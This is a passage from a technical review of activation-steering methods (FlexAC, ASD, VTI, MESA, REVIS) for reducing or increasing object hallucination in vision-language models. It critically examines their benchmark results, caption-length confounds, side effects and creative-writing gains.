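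Qwen-VL's captions also became a fifth shorter. If every mentioned object were equally likely to be invented, that shortening alone would lower CHAIR-S from 40.6% to about 34%, which is roughly a third of the actual reduction. Shortening could account for more if errors cluster towards the end of captions. *Activation Steering Decoding* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate rises with caption length, sharply at around 80 tokens. But shortening could explain the whole reduction on Qwen-VL only if about 42% of the objects in the missing text were invented, compared with 5% in the text that remained.

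A simple check would be to cut the unsteered captions to the length of the steered ones and score them again, but Yuan and colleagues report no check of this kind. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026) did something similar for their own steering method in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*. They cut both steered and unsteered captions to 64 tokens, and the steered ones still had much lower CHAIR-S on all four models tested.

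Shorter captions can't explain the result on LLaVA-1.5. Its captions shrank by only 2%, which by the same calculation would lower CHAIR-S by less than one point, but CHAIR-S fell by 14 points. However, the model mentioned fewer of the listed objects in almost the same number of words, so it must have written more about other things, such as colours, actions or unlisted objects, which CHAIR does not check for accuracy.

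*Beyond Visual Enhancement* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) steered a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, towards its visual tokens with a strong, fixed push. CHAIR-S fell from 56.0% to 39.0%, but the answers shrank from 404 to 200 tokens and CHAIR-I barely moved, from 10.0% to 9.3%. The shorter answers could account for the entire fall in CHAIR-S. FlexAC reduced CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I by similar proportions on all three models, which is better evidence that the captions became more accurate.

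### More "yes" answers on POPE

Subtracting the vector raised F1 on POPE from 85.6% to 87.1% on Qwen-VL and from 86.5% to 87.9% on LLaVA-1.5. In both models, recall rose but precision fell. On Qwen-VL, recall went from 79.3% to 85.1% and precision from 92.9% to 89.3%. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny's scores hardly changed.

Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so precision and recall determine how often a model answers "yes":

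share of "yes" answers = 0.5 × recall / precision

For Qwen-VL this gives 43% before steering and 48% after. For LLaVA-1.5 it gives 45% and 51%. The correct share is 50%, so both models had been denying too many objects, and a general push towards "yes" could raise their scores. Precision and recall also give the number of mistakes of each kind in each variant's 3,000 questions. The questions about present objects are the same in all three variants:

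| Model | Present objects denied | Absent objects affirmed, random | Absent objects affirmed, popular | Absent objects affirmed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 310 → 224 | 32 → 76 | 80 → 122 | 160 → 260 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 270 → 168 | 51 → 89 | 104 → 171 | 189 → 330 |

In every variant, steering made both models more likely to say that an absent object was present. On the adversarial questions, steering added more hallucinations than the wrong "no" answers it corrected, so accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.9% on Qwen-VL and from 84.7% to 83.4% on LLaVA-1.5. Qwen-VL's adversarial F1 still rose because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers.

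Psychologists separate the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say "yes" with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of present objects affirmed) − z(share of absent objects affirmed)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. On the adversarial questions, d′ was 2.06 for both models before steering. Afterwards it was 1.98 for Qwen-VL and 1.99 for LLaVA-1.5. Steering therefore mostly changed how readily the models answered "yes", and made neither better at distinguishing objects that were in the image from plausible ones that were not.

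This doesn't fit well with the claim that subtracting the vector suppresses association, because weaker association should help most on the adversarial questions, which target it directly. Captions and questions may depend on association differently, since the model has to introduce an absent vase itself in a caption, whereas a POPE question already names it. Subtraction might make the model less likely to mention objects that aren't in the image, while some unrelated part of the vector makes it more likely to answer "yes".

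Running POPE in the creative setting would help test this, because adding a vector with such a component should make "yes" answers rarer. Yuan and colleagues do not report POPE results for that setting.

Methods that use no association vector can have the same effect. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, VAF raised LLaVA-1.5's overall F1 slightly and lowered its adversarial accuracy to 83.2%. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) reports larger shifts for two other training-free methods, VDD-None and PAI, which raised the same model's overall F1 by about 2 points and lowered its adversarial accuracy by 4 to 5. A small gain in F1 on POPE is therefore weak evidence of better grounding, and the evidence for FlexAC's faithful setting comes mainly from the captions.

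### A vector from unprompted mistakes

Su and colleagues also steer away from hallucination, but they build their vector from mistakes the model makes without being told to invent anything. In their method, activation steering decoding (ASD), the model describes 1,000 MSCOCO photographs. If a sentence mentions a listed object that isn't in the photograph, they label every token in that sentence as hallucinated. The steering vector at each layer is the average hidden state of the other tokens minus the average for the hallucinated ones, so adding it should make answers more grounded.

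In a preliminary test, a simple classifier distinguished the two kinds of token with 82% accuracy using LLaVA-1.5's middle layers. That figure may be too high because Su and colleagues split the data randomly by token, so tokens from the same sentence, which all have the same label, could appear in both the training and test sets. Invented objects also become more common later in a caption, so the labels partly reflect position, and part of the vector may represent whether a token comes early or late.

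ASD runs the model twice for each new token, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and combines the two sets of word scores:

final score = (1 + c) × score with vector added − c × score with vector subtracted

The number c sets the weight of the contrast. Suppose c is 1 and "table" scores 2 with the vector added and 3 with it subtracted, while "couch" scores 2 and 1.5. The final scores are 2 + (2 − 3) = 1 for "table" and 2 + (2 − 1.5) = 2.5 for "couch", so the model prefers "couch" to the word that scored higher when the vector was subtracted. The contrast allows a smaller change to the hidden states. When Su and colleagues used addition alone, accuracy on POPE's MSCOCO questions rose by at most 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the full method. A strength of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 3 points or more on questions about two other image collections.

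On LLaVA-1.5, ASD reduced CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 40.0% and CHAIR-I from 14.7% to 11.3%. Coverage fell by 0.8 points, compared with 4.7 for FlexAC. A vector built from just 100 photographs reduced CHAIR-S almost as much, to 40.4%. Running both passes in parallel added 12% to 19% to the computing time.

ASD also raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE's MSCOCO questions, from 86.0% to 87.9%, but it did so by moving the model in the opposite direction from FlexAC. Su and colleagues give accuracy and F1, from which the share of "yes" answers follows:

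share of "yes" answers = ((1 + F1) / 2 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

The share fell from about 56% to 49%. The proportion of absent objects that the model reported as present fell from about 21% to 11%, so the gain in F1 here did come from fewer hallucinations.

The unsteered LLaVA-1.5 evidently answered "yes" too often in Su and colleagues' study and too rarely in Yuan and colleagues' study, even though its F1 was almost the same in both. Differences in question wording or evaluation software could explain this. Both methods brought the model close to an even split between "yes" and "no", so whether steering appears to raise or lower the share of "yes" answers on POPE may depend partly on what that share was in the test setup before steering.

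### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Caption scores also vary between papers. For the unsteered 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a CHAIR-S of 46.0%, Yuan and colleagues report 50.8%, Ma and colleagues report 51.4%, and Wu, Zhang and Song report 57.6%. For unsteered Qwen-VL, Yuan and colleagues report 40.6% and Wu, Zhang and Song report 50.8%.

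Each group draws its own sample of photographs, usually 500, but chance is unlikely to produce gaps of 10 points or more between their results. One likely cause is the limit on caption length, because a short limit cuts off the later part of a caption, where invented objects are most common. Wu, Zhang and Song let captions run to 512 tokens, while Wu and colleagues stopped them at 64 in one REVIS comparison.

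Copying a score from one paper into another can mislead. Zhang and colleagues list ASD's published CHAIR-S of 40.0% beside their own unsteered score of 46.0%, which makes ASD's 11-point reduction look like 6 points. Results can also differ when two groups run the same method. VTI's CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 is 35.8% in Zhang and colleagues' results and 48.8% in those of Ma and colleagues. FlexAC's 36.6% and ASD's 40.0% come from separate studies, so comparing them doesn't establish which method works better.

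### Replications and newer models

As of late 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated FlexAC's faithful setting. The steering papers by Ma and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wu, Zhang and Song all leave it out of their comparisons.

The closest outside support comes from Wu, Zhang and Song, who steered LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL at layers 11 to 14 with vectors built from conflicts between an image and either text or common knowledge. CHAIR-S fell from 57.6% to 35.8% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 50.8% to 38.0% on Qwen-VL. On LLaVA-1.5, steering from layer 16 onwards had almost no effect, and steering in the first nine layers made the model repeat itself. These results fit Yuan and colleagues' choice of layers 11 to 13 for the same model, although the experiments did not test their vector.

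Yuan and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, but steering can also reduce hallucination in later ones. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues cut CHAIR-S from 24.0% to 12.0%, while coverage fell from 86.7% to 83.9%. Their method adjusts the steering strength at every token according to how much the image affects the next word, and it refines the vectors using answers that people have corrected.

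But a method that works on an older model may not work on a newer one. Ma and colleagues' adaptive method lowered CHAIR-S on Qwen3.5-9B from 47.4% to 40.0%, but coverage fell by 7 points. VTI, which had helped on LLaVA-1.5, left CHAIR-S unchanged, and MemVR raised it to 61.0%.

Whether to add or subtract a vector may need checking on each model. One of Wu, Zhang and Song's vectors represents reliance on the image over the text. Adding it reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 57.6% to 36.6%. On Qwen-VL, however, adding it made hallucination slightly worse, while subtracting it lowered CHAIR-S from 50.8% to 41.0%. Subtracting FlexAC's vector reduced hallucination on all three models that Yuan and colleagues tried, but anyone building one for a current model would have to confirm that subtraction has the same effect.

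## Side effects of subtraction and ways to reduce them

Subtracting FlexAC's vector shortened Qwen-VL's captions by a fifth. Other methods that steer towards grounding also change how long the model writes, which words it uses and how well it answers unrelated questions. The usual explanation is entanglement, which means that a steering vector contains components unrelated to the intended behaviour. We can write such a vector as a sum:

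v = v_hallucination + v_other

Steering at strength α multiplies both the useful part of the vector and the part that causes side effects by α, so lowering α weakens the benefit along with the side effects. To reduce side effects while keeping more of the benefit, researchers have to find a vector with less of the unwanted part or steer fewer tokens.

### Captions that end early

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* examines the side effects of VTI, which adds vectors at every layer, and Nullu, which removes directions from the model's weights. It also introduces a method called MESA. The results come from captions of 1,000 MSCOCO photographs:

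| Model | Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 48.8 | 13.4 | 77.7 | 98.7 |
| | VTI | 40.7 | 12.0 | 75.1 | 80.3 |
| | Nullu | 44.8 | 13.0 | 75.1 | 97.8 |
| | MESA | 31.0 | 8.6 | 75.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL | None | 38.7 | 14.3 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| | VTI | 31.4 | 9.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 |
| | Nullu | 34.2 | 10.3 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| | MESA | 29.0 | 8.2 | 72.7 | 83.7 |

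VTI made LLaVA-1.5's captions 19% shorter. If every mentioned object were equally likely to be invented, the shorter length alone would lower CHAIR-S to about 42%, close to the 40.7% in the table. The same calculation gives 34% for Qwen-VL, whose CHAIR-I fell by about a third, so VTI made that model's captions more accurate as well as shorter.

A model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token, which competes with ordinary tokens at every step. The end-of-sequence margin is the lead of the best ordinary token:

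margin = highest score of any other token − score of the end-of-sequence token

If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, as it did in these tests, the caption ends as soon as the end-of-sequence token scores highest. Suppose that after a full stop "The" scores 14 and the end-of-sequence token scores 13, so the model starts another sentence. If steering changes the scores to 13.6 and 13.8, the caption ends there. In the middle of a sentence, the end-of-sequence token presumably scores much further below the top token, so the same change would rarely cut a sentence in half. It would remove whole sentences from the end of the caption, where invented objects are most common.

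Steered and unsteered models soon write different captions, which makes their margins hard to compare. The MESA paper therefore compared LLaVA-1.5 with and without VTI on the same fixed text, recording the scores at each step. The margin was consistently lower with VTI, and captions became shorter as VTI's strength increased.

Liu and colleagues, who developed VTI, call generating less content a "straightforward, though unremarkable" way to reduce hallucination. To keep caption lengths similar, they lowered the visual strength to 0.2 and the textual strength to 0.4, from 0.9 in their other tests. With these settings, VTI reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 35.8%, while the average length fell only from 102 to 94 words and coverage rose slightly. VTI therefore does not have to cause early stopping, although it may with other settings.

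The lengths of the example captions may explain part of the effect. In the one pair that Liu and colleagues print, the accurate caption has about 130 words and the altered one about 80. VTI computes its textual vector from the difference between the hidden states at the ends of the two captions, so this pair also contributes the difference between finishing a long caption and a short one. Adding that difference could make the model behave as if it had already written more. One pair is weak evidence, but building the vector from captions of equal length would be an easy test.

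### A shift towards rarer words

Nullu left the length almost unchanged but altered the vocabulary. In ordinary text, a word's frequency falls in a regular way with its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law:

frequency ∝ 1 / rankˢ

When s is 1, the hundredth most common word appears 1% as often as the most common one. When s is 0.9, it appears 1.6% as often. Nullu lowered s for LLaVA-1.5, so the model used common words less and rare words more.

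The MESA paper warns that this shift in vocabulary could make answers too specific and increase the risk of hallucination. Its own results don't show such harm, since Nullu lowered both CHAIR scores on both models. Yang and colleagues, who developed Nullu, found that captions overlapped with human-written ones as much after the edit as before. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, rated the edited LLaVA-1.5 higher for accuracy (6.5 against 5.9 out of 10) and for detail (5.6 against 5.0). The vocabulary does shift, but the evidence doesn't show that this makes answers worse.

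### MESA: learning a more selective contrast

Methods such as VTI's visual intervention derive a vector by comparing a model's states for an intact image and a randomly damaged one. MESA argues that random damage disrupts text generation as a whole, so the vector mixes hallucination with changes in length and word choice. It instead trains a small adjustment to the visual tokens, meant to induce hallucination without changing the model's other predictions.

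They first run the model on each image in its original form and in several degraded forms, including blurred, noisy, partly masked and cut up like a jigsaw. They also run it without the image. Each time, they save the model's scores for the first token of its answer. A two-layer network then learns to produce an adjustment for every visual token, with each number limited to between −1 and 1. Training minimises

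loss = Σ wₖ KL(P_adjusted ‖ P_degraded,k) + KL(P_adjusted ‖ P_original)

P stands for the next-token probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and k indexes the types of image degradation. The first term pulls the model's predictions towards those it makes from degraded images. The weights wₖ are larger for degradations that change the predictions more. The second term pulls the probabilities back towards their original values, except for those of the five most probable tokens. These tokens account for about 85% of the probability, and the researchers expect hallucination to arise mainly from changes among them.

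MESA then subtracts the hidden states with the adjustment from those without it, and uses principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences. During generation, it adds this direction at every layer and no longer uses the small network. The base model's weights stay frozen, but the small network has to be trained, so MESA is not strictly training-free.

MESA reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S by 17.8 points to 31.0%, with captions averaging 93.5 words. Shorter captions can account for less than 2 of those points. The end-of-sequence margin and word frequencies stayed close to those of the unsteered model. On AMBER, MESA lowered the share of descriptions with any hallucination from 36.4% to 27.4%, while coverage fell only from 50.9% to 50.4%. VTI and Nullu each lowered AMBER coverage by about 3 points.

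It is less clear why MESA works. Training with only the first term of the loss produced a vector that reduced CHAIR-S only to 46.4% and lengthened captions to 104 words. With only the second term, which has no hallucination target, CHAIR-S fell further, to 41.6%. The two terms together did much better than either alone, but these results don't fully fit the idea that the first supplies the hallucination signal and the second cleans it. The training also uses scores for only the first token of an answer, where a model would hardly ever stop, so it doesn't directly protect the end-of-sequence margin.

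MESA also has side effects. With tokens drawn at random instead of always taking the most probable one, MESA shortened captions by 8 to 11 words and reduced coverage by 1 to 4 points, depending on the sampling method. Random sampling can select the end-of-sequence token even when its score isn't the highest, so a small reduction in the margin would matter more. Raising the strength from 1.4 to 1.6 reduced coverage considerably even without sampling.

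### Losses on other tasks

MESA's tests focus on hallucination and image description, so they would miss damage to skills such as reading text or solving problems. Wu and colleagues tested VTI more broadly before developing REVIS. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VTI cut the overall MM-Vet score from 70.2 to 56.4. Within MM-Vet, the knowledge score fell from 58.6 to 39.9 and the writing score from 59.0 to 37.8, while the mathematics score rose from 72.7 to 76.9.

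Shorter answers could explain some of the loss in writing, but not the drop in VTI's MME total from 2,328 to 2,084, because MME questions require only "yes" or "no". On LLaVA-1.5, the MM-Vet score fell much less, from 35.9 to 32.9. Wu and colleagues do not report the strengths they used for VTI, so a lower strength might have reduced the scores less.

VTI's effect on Qwen2.5-VL's captions depended on the length limit. CHAIR-S fell from 14% to 9% with a limit of 64 tokens and from 28% to 24% with a limit of 128, but rose from 31% to 35% with a limit of 512. A method that looks helpful on short captions may therefore do nothing for long ones. However, these scores come from 100 photographs, so the rise represents only four captions and could easily be chance. CHAIR-I still fell slightly at 512 tokens, from 8.1% to 7.5%.

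### REVIS: removing the component for guessing

Wu and colleagues measured what the image contributes to the hidden states, instead of comparing accurate and hallucinated captions. They gave the model the same correct caption with and without the image and averaged the difference. Adding this raw visual vector worked better than VTI at strengths below 0.4, but performance deteriorated quickly above 0.5. Near 0.7, both CHAIR scores dropped to zero because the output was empty or repeated itself endlessly, a failure that would show up immediately in a measure of coverage.

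Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the raw visual vector being entangled with the model's tendency to guess from language alone. To estimate this tendency, they give the model no image and subtract the hidden state for a refusal, such as "I don't see any image here", from the hidden state for a hallucinated caption. In the deep layers, the resulting "prior" vector pointed in a similar direction to the raw visual vector.

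To separate the two, they subtract some multiple c of the prior vector p from the raw vector r, so that the result is at right angles to p. Two vectors are at right angles when their dot product is zero:

(r − cp) · p = 0, so c = (r · p) / |p|²

The purified vector is therefore

v = r − ((r · p) / |p|²) p

Suppose r is (5, 5) and p is (3, 1). Their dot product is 20 and |p|² is 10, so c is 2 and the purified vector is (5, 5) − (6, 2) = (−1, 3). Its dot product with p is −3 + 3 = 0, so adding it no longer moves the hidden state along p.

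The purified vector tolerated higher strengths, and Wu and colleagues chose 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This may be partly because the purified vector is shorter. In the example, the raw vector's length is 7.1 and the purified vector's is 3.2, so the purified vector at a strength of 1.57 pushes as far as the raw one at 0.7. The more similar r and p are, the more the projection shortens the vector. Scaling both vectors to the same length before comparing them would show how much the change of direction helps by itself.

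The prior vector may also represent more than guessing. It compares a fluent description with a refusal, so it includes any general difference between describing and declining. Subtracting it could remove something useful along with the guessing.

### Why a right angle does not rule out side effects

Two vectors that are orthogonal in one layer may not be orthogonal in a later one. Suppose a later layer turns every state (x, y) into (x + y, y). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Steering along the second vector would then also affect any later computation that uses the component along the first.

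Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how common side effects are in three open models, using text prompts. They steered each model towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering with random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

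The similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of the two vectors is applied, while their similarity doesn't. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Projection can remove a known component at one layer, but related behaviour may still change.

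Ong and colleagues also found that a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects. It ranged from terse answers to more elaborate ones that showed more initiative. This makes VTI's shorter captions less surprising, although their tests didn't involve images. REVIS may avoid some of these effects because it steers close to the last layer, where little computation remains to mix the directions, whereas Ong and colleagues steered near the middle.

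### Steering only some tokens

REVIS also limits steering to tokens that seem likely to be hallucinated. At the chosen layer, it computes the risk score from its layer search, R(h) = −cos(h, v), for the current hidden state. It compares this with a threshold τ and sets the strength as follows:

strength = α if R(h) > τ, otherwise 0

Wu and colleagues set the risk threshold τ from the hidden states behind correct answers to yes-or-no questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B they used the 80th percentile, so a fifth of those states would still trigger steering. If τ is −0.10, a state with a cosine of 0.15 to the visual vector has a risk of −0.15 and stays unchanged, while one with a cosine of 0.05 has a risk of −0.05 and is steered at full strength. FlexAC's calibration, by contrast, never reduces the strength below 0.5.

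The gate helped some models much more than others. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing it left CHAIR-S at 25% and raised MM-Vet slightly, from 72.2 to 72.6. On LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S was 26% with the gate, 34% without it, and 30% for the unsteered model. On LLaVA-1.5, steering without the gate caused collapse. One caption of a ribbon-cutting ceremony broke off mid-sentence and kept repeating the word "until". The vector was already purified, so projection alone doesn't prevent collapse.

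Even with the gate, the caption of the same photograph mentioned people wearing ties in three consecutive sentences. In another example, a strength of 1.1 added details such as a yellow racquet to the description of a young tennis player, but at 1.5 the model produced only "image.jpg" and a closing bracket.

### Results across models

Wu and colleagues tested the full method on seven models, using 100 photographs for CHAIR:

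| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54 → 30 | 15.8 → 14.2 | 35.9 → 33.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30 → 26 | 7.5 → 6.3 | 47.0 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31 → 25 | 8.1 → 8.2 | 70.2 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52 → 46 | 11.1 → 9.0 | 74.3 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45 → 43 | 9.1 → 7.9 | Not reported |
| InternVL3-8B | 29 → 24 | 8.4 → 7.9 | Not reported |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30 → 23 | 9.1 → 5.7 | Not reported |

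Most of the individual reductions in CHAIR-S are small enough to be due to chance, but all seven models improved, which is stronger evidence than any single reduction. The size of the gain on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is uncertain because Wu and colleagues tried six strengths from 1.0 to 2.0 and got CHAIR-S scores between 25% and 30%, with an average of about 28%. The 25% in the table is the best of the six.

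REVIS preserved general ability much better than VTI on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where its MME total also rose slightly, to 2,345. The advantage nearly disappeared on LLaVA-1.5, where REVIS scored 33.5 on MM-Vet, compared with 32.9 for VTI and 35.9 without steering. Wu and colleagues call this score stable, but the model's strengths changed considerably, with recognition falling from 41.9 to 36.1 and spatial awareness rising from 26.9 to 34.7.

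REVIS reports neither coverage nor caption length, so the method may share VTI's tendency to shorten captions. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell by 44% but CHAIR-I by only 10%. If each mentioned object had the same independent chance of being invented, these scores would imply that the average number of objects mentioned per caption fell from about 4.5 to 2.3. That estimate is crude because invented objects tend to cluster, but we would expect this pattern if the model mentioned fewer objects. The InternVL3.5 results are better evidence of improved accuracy, because CHAIR-I fell by more than a third.

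### FlexAC on general benchmarks

Yuan and colleagues checked whether FlexAC damages other abilities in either direction. On Qwen-VL, they found that both settings performed similarly to the unsteered model across most categories of MME and two broader benchmarks, MMMU and MMStar. They then ran 11 more benchmarks, with scores given here out of 100:

| Benchmark | No steering | Faithful setting | Creative setting |
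|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 39.8 | 37.3 | 38.2 |
| MMBench | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| SEED-Bench | 63.8 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| MMMB | 70.3 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 48.6 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| CVBench | 54.9 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| AI2D | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| TextVQA | 60.7 | 59.8 | 60.8 |
| ChartQA | 48.4 | 45.9 | 49.4 |
| DocVQA | 57.8 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| OCRVQA | 47.5 | 45.8 | 49.7 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that FlexAC does not harm general capabilities. This is roughly true on average, as scores fell by about 0.5 points in the faithful setting and 0.3 in the creative one. No score changed by more than 2.5 points, whereas VTI lowered the MM-Vet score by almost 14 points, although the two methods were tested on different models. They report no repeated runs or margins of error, so some of the small differences are probably noise.

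The faithful setting's losses follow a pattern, however. This setting lowered the scores on all four benchmarks that involve reading text in images (the last four in the table) and raised them on all three that Yuan and colleagues classify as vision-centric (RealWorldQA, CVBench and AI2D). The creative setting raised the scores on two of the text-reading benchmarks, ChartQA and OCRVQA, which would be a coincidence if the changes were only noise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger association helps the model connect text with related objects. If they are right, subtracting the vector weakens associations that help with reading.

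Someone who wants accurate answers about a chart would naturally choose the faithful setting, but it lowered the ChartQA score by 2.4 points. They would do better with steering off. The faithful setting's largest loss was on MM-Vet, where answers are open-ended. Most of the other benchmarks need only a choice or a few words as an answer, so they cannot show whether steering makes responses end early or changes their vocabulary. Nobody has yet reported the end-of-sequence margin or word frequencies for FlexAC.

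## What adding the vector does to creativity and diversity

In its creative setting, FlexAC adds the steering vector that it subtracts for factual work. This raised all three models' scores on VDAT, which measures how unrelated a model's nouns are to a photograph, and on Creation-MMBench, where GPT-4o judges creative writing about images. Yuan and colleagues compared the creative setting only with unsteered models, random vectors and methods meant to improve grounding. They did not test simpler ways to get more imaginative answers, such as changing the prompt. In tests on text models, steering has not always done better than these simpler methods.

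### Words further from the picture

| Model | No steering | HA-DPO | VCD | VAF | FlexAC, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 84.85 | Not reported | 83.69 | 84.95 | 86.58 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.89 | 85.11 | 86.83 | 86.79 | 88.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 84.54 | Not reported | 84.62 | 84.61 | 84.76 |

Adding the vector raised VDAT by 1.7 points on Qwen-VL, 1.6 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.2 on DeepSeek-VL2-tiny. If VDAT is the average cosine distance between the photograph and the nouns, the gain on LLaVA-1.5 means that the average cosine similarity fell from 0.131 to 0.115. The gain on DeepSeek-VL2-tiny is close to zero, and VCD and VAF, which are not designed to increase VDAT, still raised that model's score by almost 0.1. Subtracting the vector also had its smallest effect on this model, so its vector may be weak in both directions.

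HA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 1.8 points, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that reducing hallucination also reduces association. VCD and VAF left the score almost unchanged, but they also did little to reduce the model's hallucinations.

Some of the gain may come from the model following the instruction better, as in the survey's railway example. When asked for nouns unrelated to a picture of a snowboarder, the model in the faithful setting included "snowboarder". Scoring only the nouns that don't name something in the photograph would show whether those words are also more distant.

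### Higher rewards for creative writing

Rewards on Creation-MMBench are relative to each model's own unsteered answers:

| Model | Reward, random vector | Reward, FlexAC | Visual fidelity, none → FlexAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | Not reported | +10.92 | 6.10 → 6.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −60.49 | +4.39 | 5.32 → 5.45 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | −77.47 | +6.73 | 6.12 → 6.29 |

Qwen-VL's reward is equivalent to 22 more "somewhat better" verdicts than "somewhat worse" ones per 100 comparisons. The equivalent figure is 9 for LLaVA-1.5 and 13 for DeepSeek-VL2-tiny. Yuan and colleagues give no margins of error, but if the verdicts varied by about one step from case to case, the standard error over 765 cases would be 1.8 points. Qwen-VL's gain would then be clearly real and LLaVA-1.5's less certain. FlexAC leads VCD by only about 2 points on LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL2-tiny.

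The gains also fell in different places on different models:

| Category | Cases | Qwen-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | DeepSeek-VL2-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary writing | 120 | +15.63 | +11.88 | +0.63 |
| Everyday writing | 270 | +15.65 | +4.63 | +6.48 |
| Professional writing | 285 | +5.96 | +3.62 | +10.35 |
| Creative understanding of images | 90 | +6.11 | −3.89 | +4.17 |

(The paper appears to swap the headings for everyday writing and creative understanding on LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL2-tiny. The overall rewards match the category rewards, weighted by the number of cases, only if the two are exchanged, as they are here.)

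The vector for imaginative association helped with stories and poems on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and these are the tasks where we would expect it to help most. On DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, it hardly changed literary writing and helped most with professional tasks such as lesson plans. The literary category has few cases, so its standard error would be about 4.6 points under the same assumption, which is too small to explain the whole difference between +15.63 and +0.63.

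Yuan and colleagues tested random vectors to see whether any disturbance of the hidden states would make answers seem more creative. The random vectors clearly did not, but their reward of −77 corresponds to an average verdict of −1.5, halfway between "somewhat worse" and "much worse", which suggests that the text had broken down. In Ong and colleagues' work, by contrast, random vectors barely changed a text model's behaviour. Yuan and colleagues do not report how long their random vectors were. If they were longer than the steering vector, the test shows only that a large change in an arbitrary direction ruins the output. A vector as long as the steering vector but with an unrelated meaning, such as "write longer answers", would be a more demanding control.

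### The claim of a 5.8-fold improvement

The paper's abstract reports "up to a 5.8× improvement in creativity" on Creation-MMBench. No such ratio can be computed from the reward, because the unsteered model scores zero. Even with another baseline, the ratio would depend on the numbers assigned to the judges' verdicts. If the five verdicts ran from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2, Qwen-VL's average would rise from 3.00 to 3.22, an increase of 7%.

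The number may come from literary writing on Qwen-VL, where FlexAC's reward was 15.63 and VCD's was −2.71. Dividing the first by the second and dropping the minus sign gives 5.8, the closest match in the results. If so, the number compares a gain with a loss and doesn't measure how much more creative the model became. The usable result for Qwen-VL is the reward of +10.92.

### When invention helps and when it is an error

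Yuan and colleagues show six pairs of Qwen-VL's answers to Creation-MMBench requests. Each pair compares a creative answer with a faithful one, so the differences combine the effects of adding the vector and subtracting it.

In one request, a new graduate supplies photographs of the ceremony and asks for a Facebook post. The creative answer names the University of Ottawa, says the writer sat in the front row and describes a speech by the university's president. The written request doesn't name a university, so unless the name appears in the photographs, perhaps on a banner, the user would be publishing a false statement about their own degree. The front-row seat matters less, but only the user can tell whether it is true. Both answers include reflections on hard work and dedication that would suit any graduation, so most of what the creative version adds is factual detail that someone has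 to check.

Another request casts the model as a psychotherapist who infers a client's personality from a photograph of a room. It asks for a description of the furnishings, then for speculation about the client, and finally for an inner monologue. Both answers mention a bench and a barbell. The faithful one adds a couch and a chair, and the creative one adds a mirror, a television and "a total of 5 books". It then treats the books as evidence that the client likes to read or is studying nutrition. If the room contains no books, this is an error that spreads from the description into the analysis. The monologue also mentions a treadmill, which matters less, because the user asked the model to make that part up. (The faithful monologue has the client exercising "during commercial breaks", so it implies a television too.)

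The third example leaves almost everything to the model, which has to continue a children's animation about dinosaurs from its opening scenes. In the faithful version, the friends sit in the sunset and recall their adventures, and nothing else happens. The creative version adds dialogue, and a baby dinosaur discovers a butterfly. These inventions could not mislead anyone, but the scene becomes repetitive. The baby wants to touch the butterfly and its mother says no, then the same happens with a worm. The baby has just found a flower when the text breaks off mid-sentence, presumably at a length limit.

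An invented detail is therefore an error only if the reader will take it as information about the picture or the user. A single request can call for both accurate details and invented ones, as the one about the room does.

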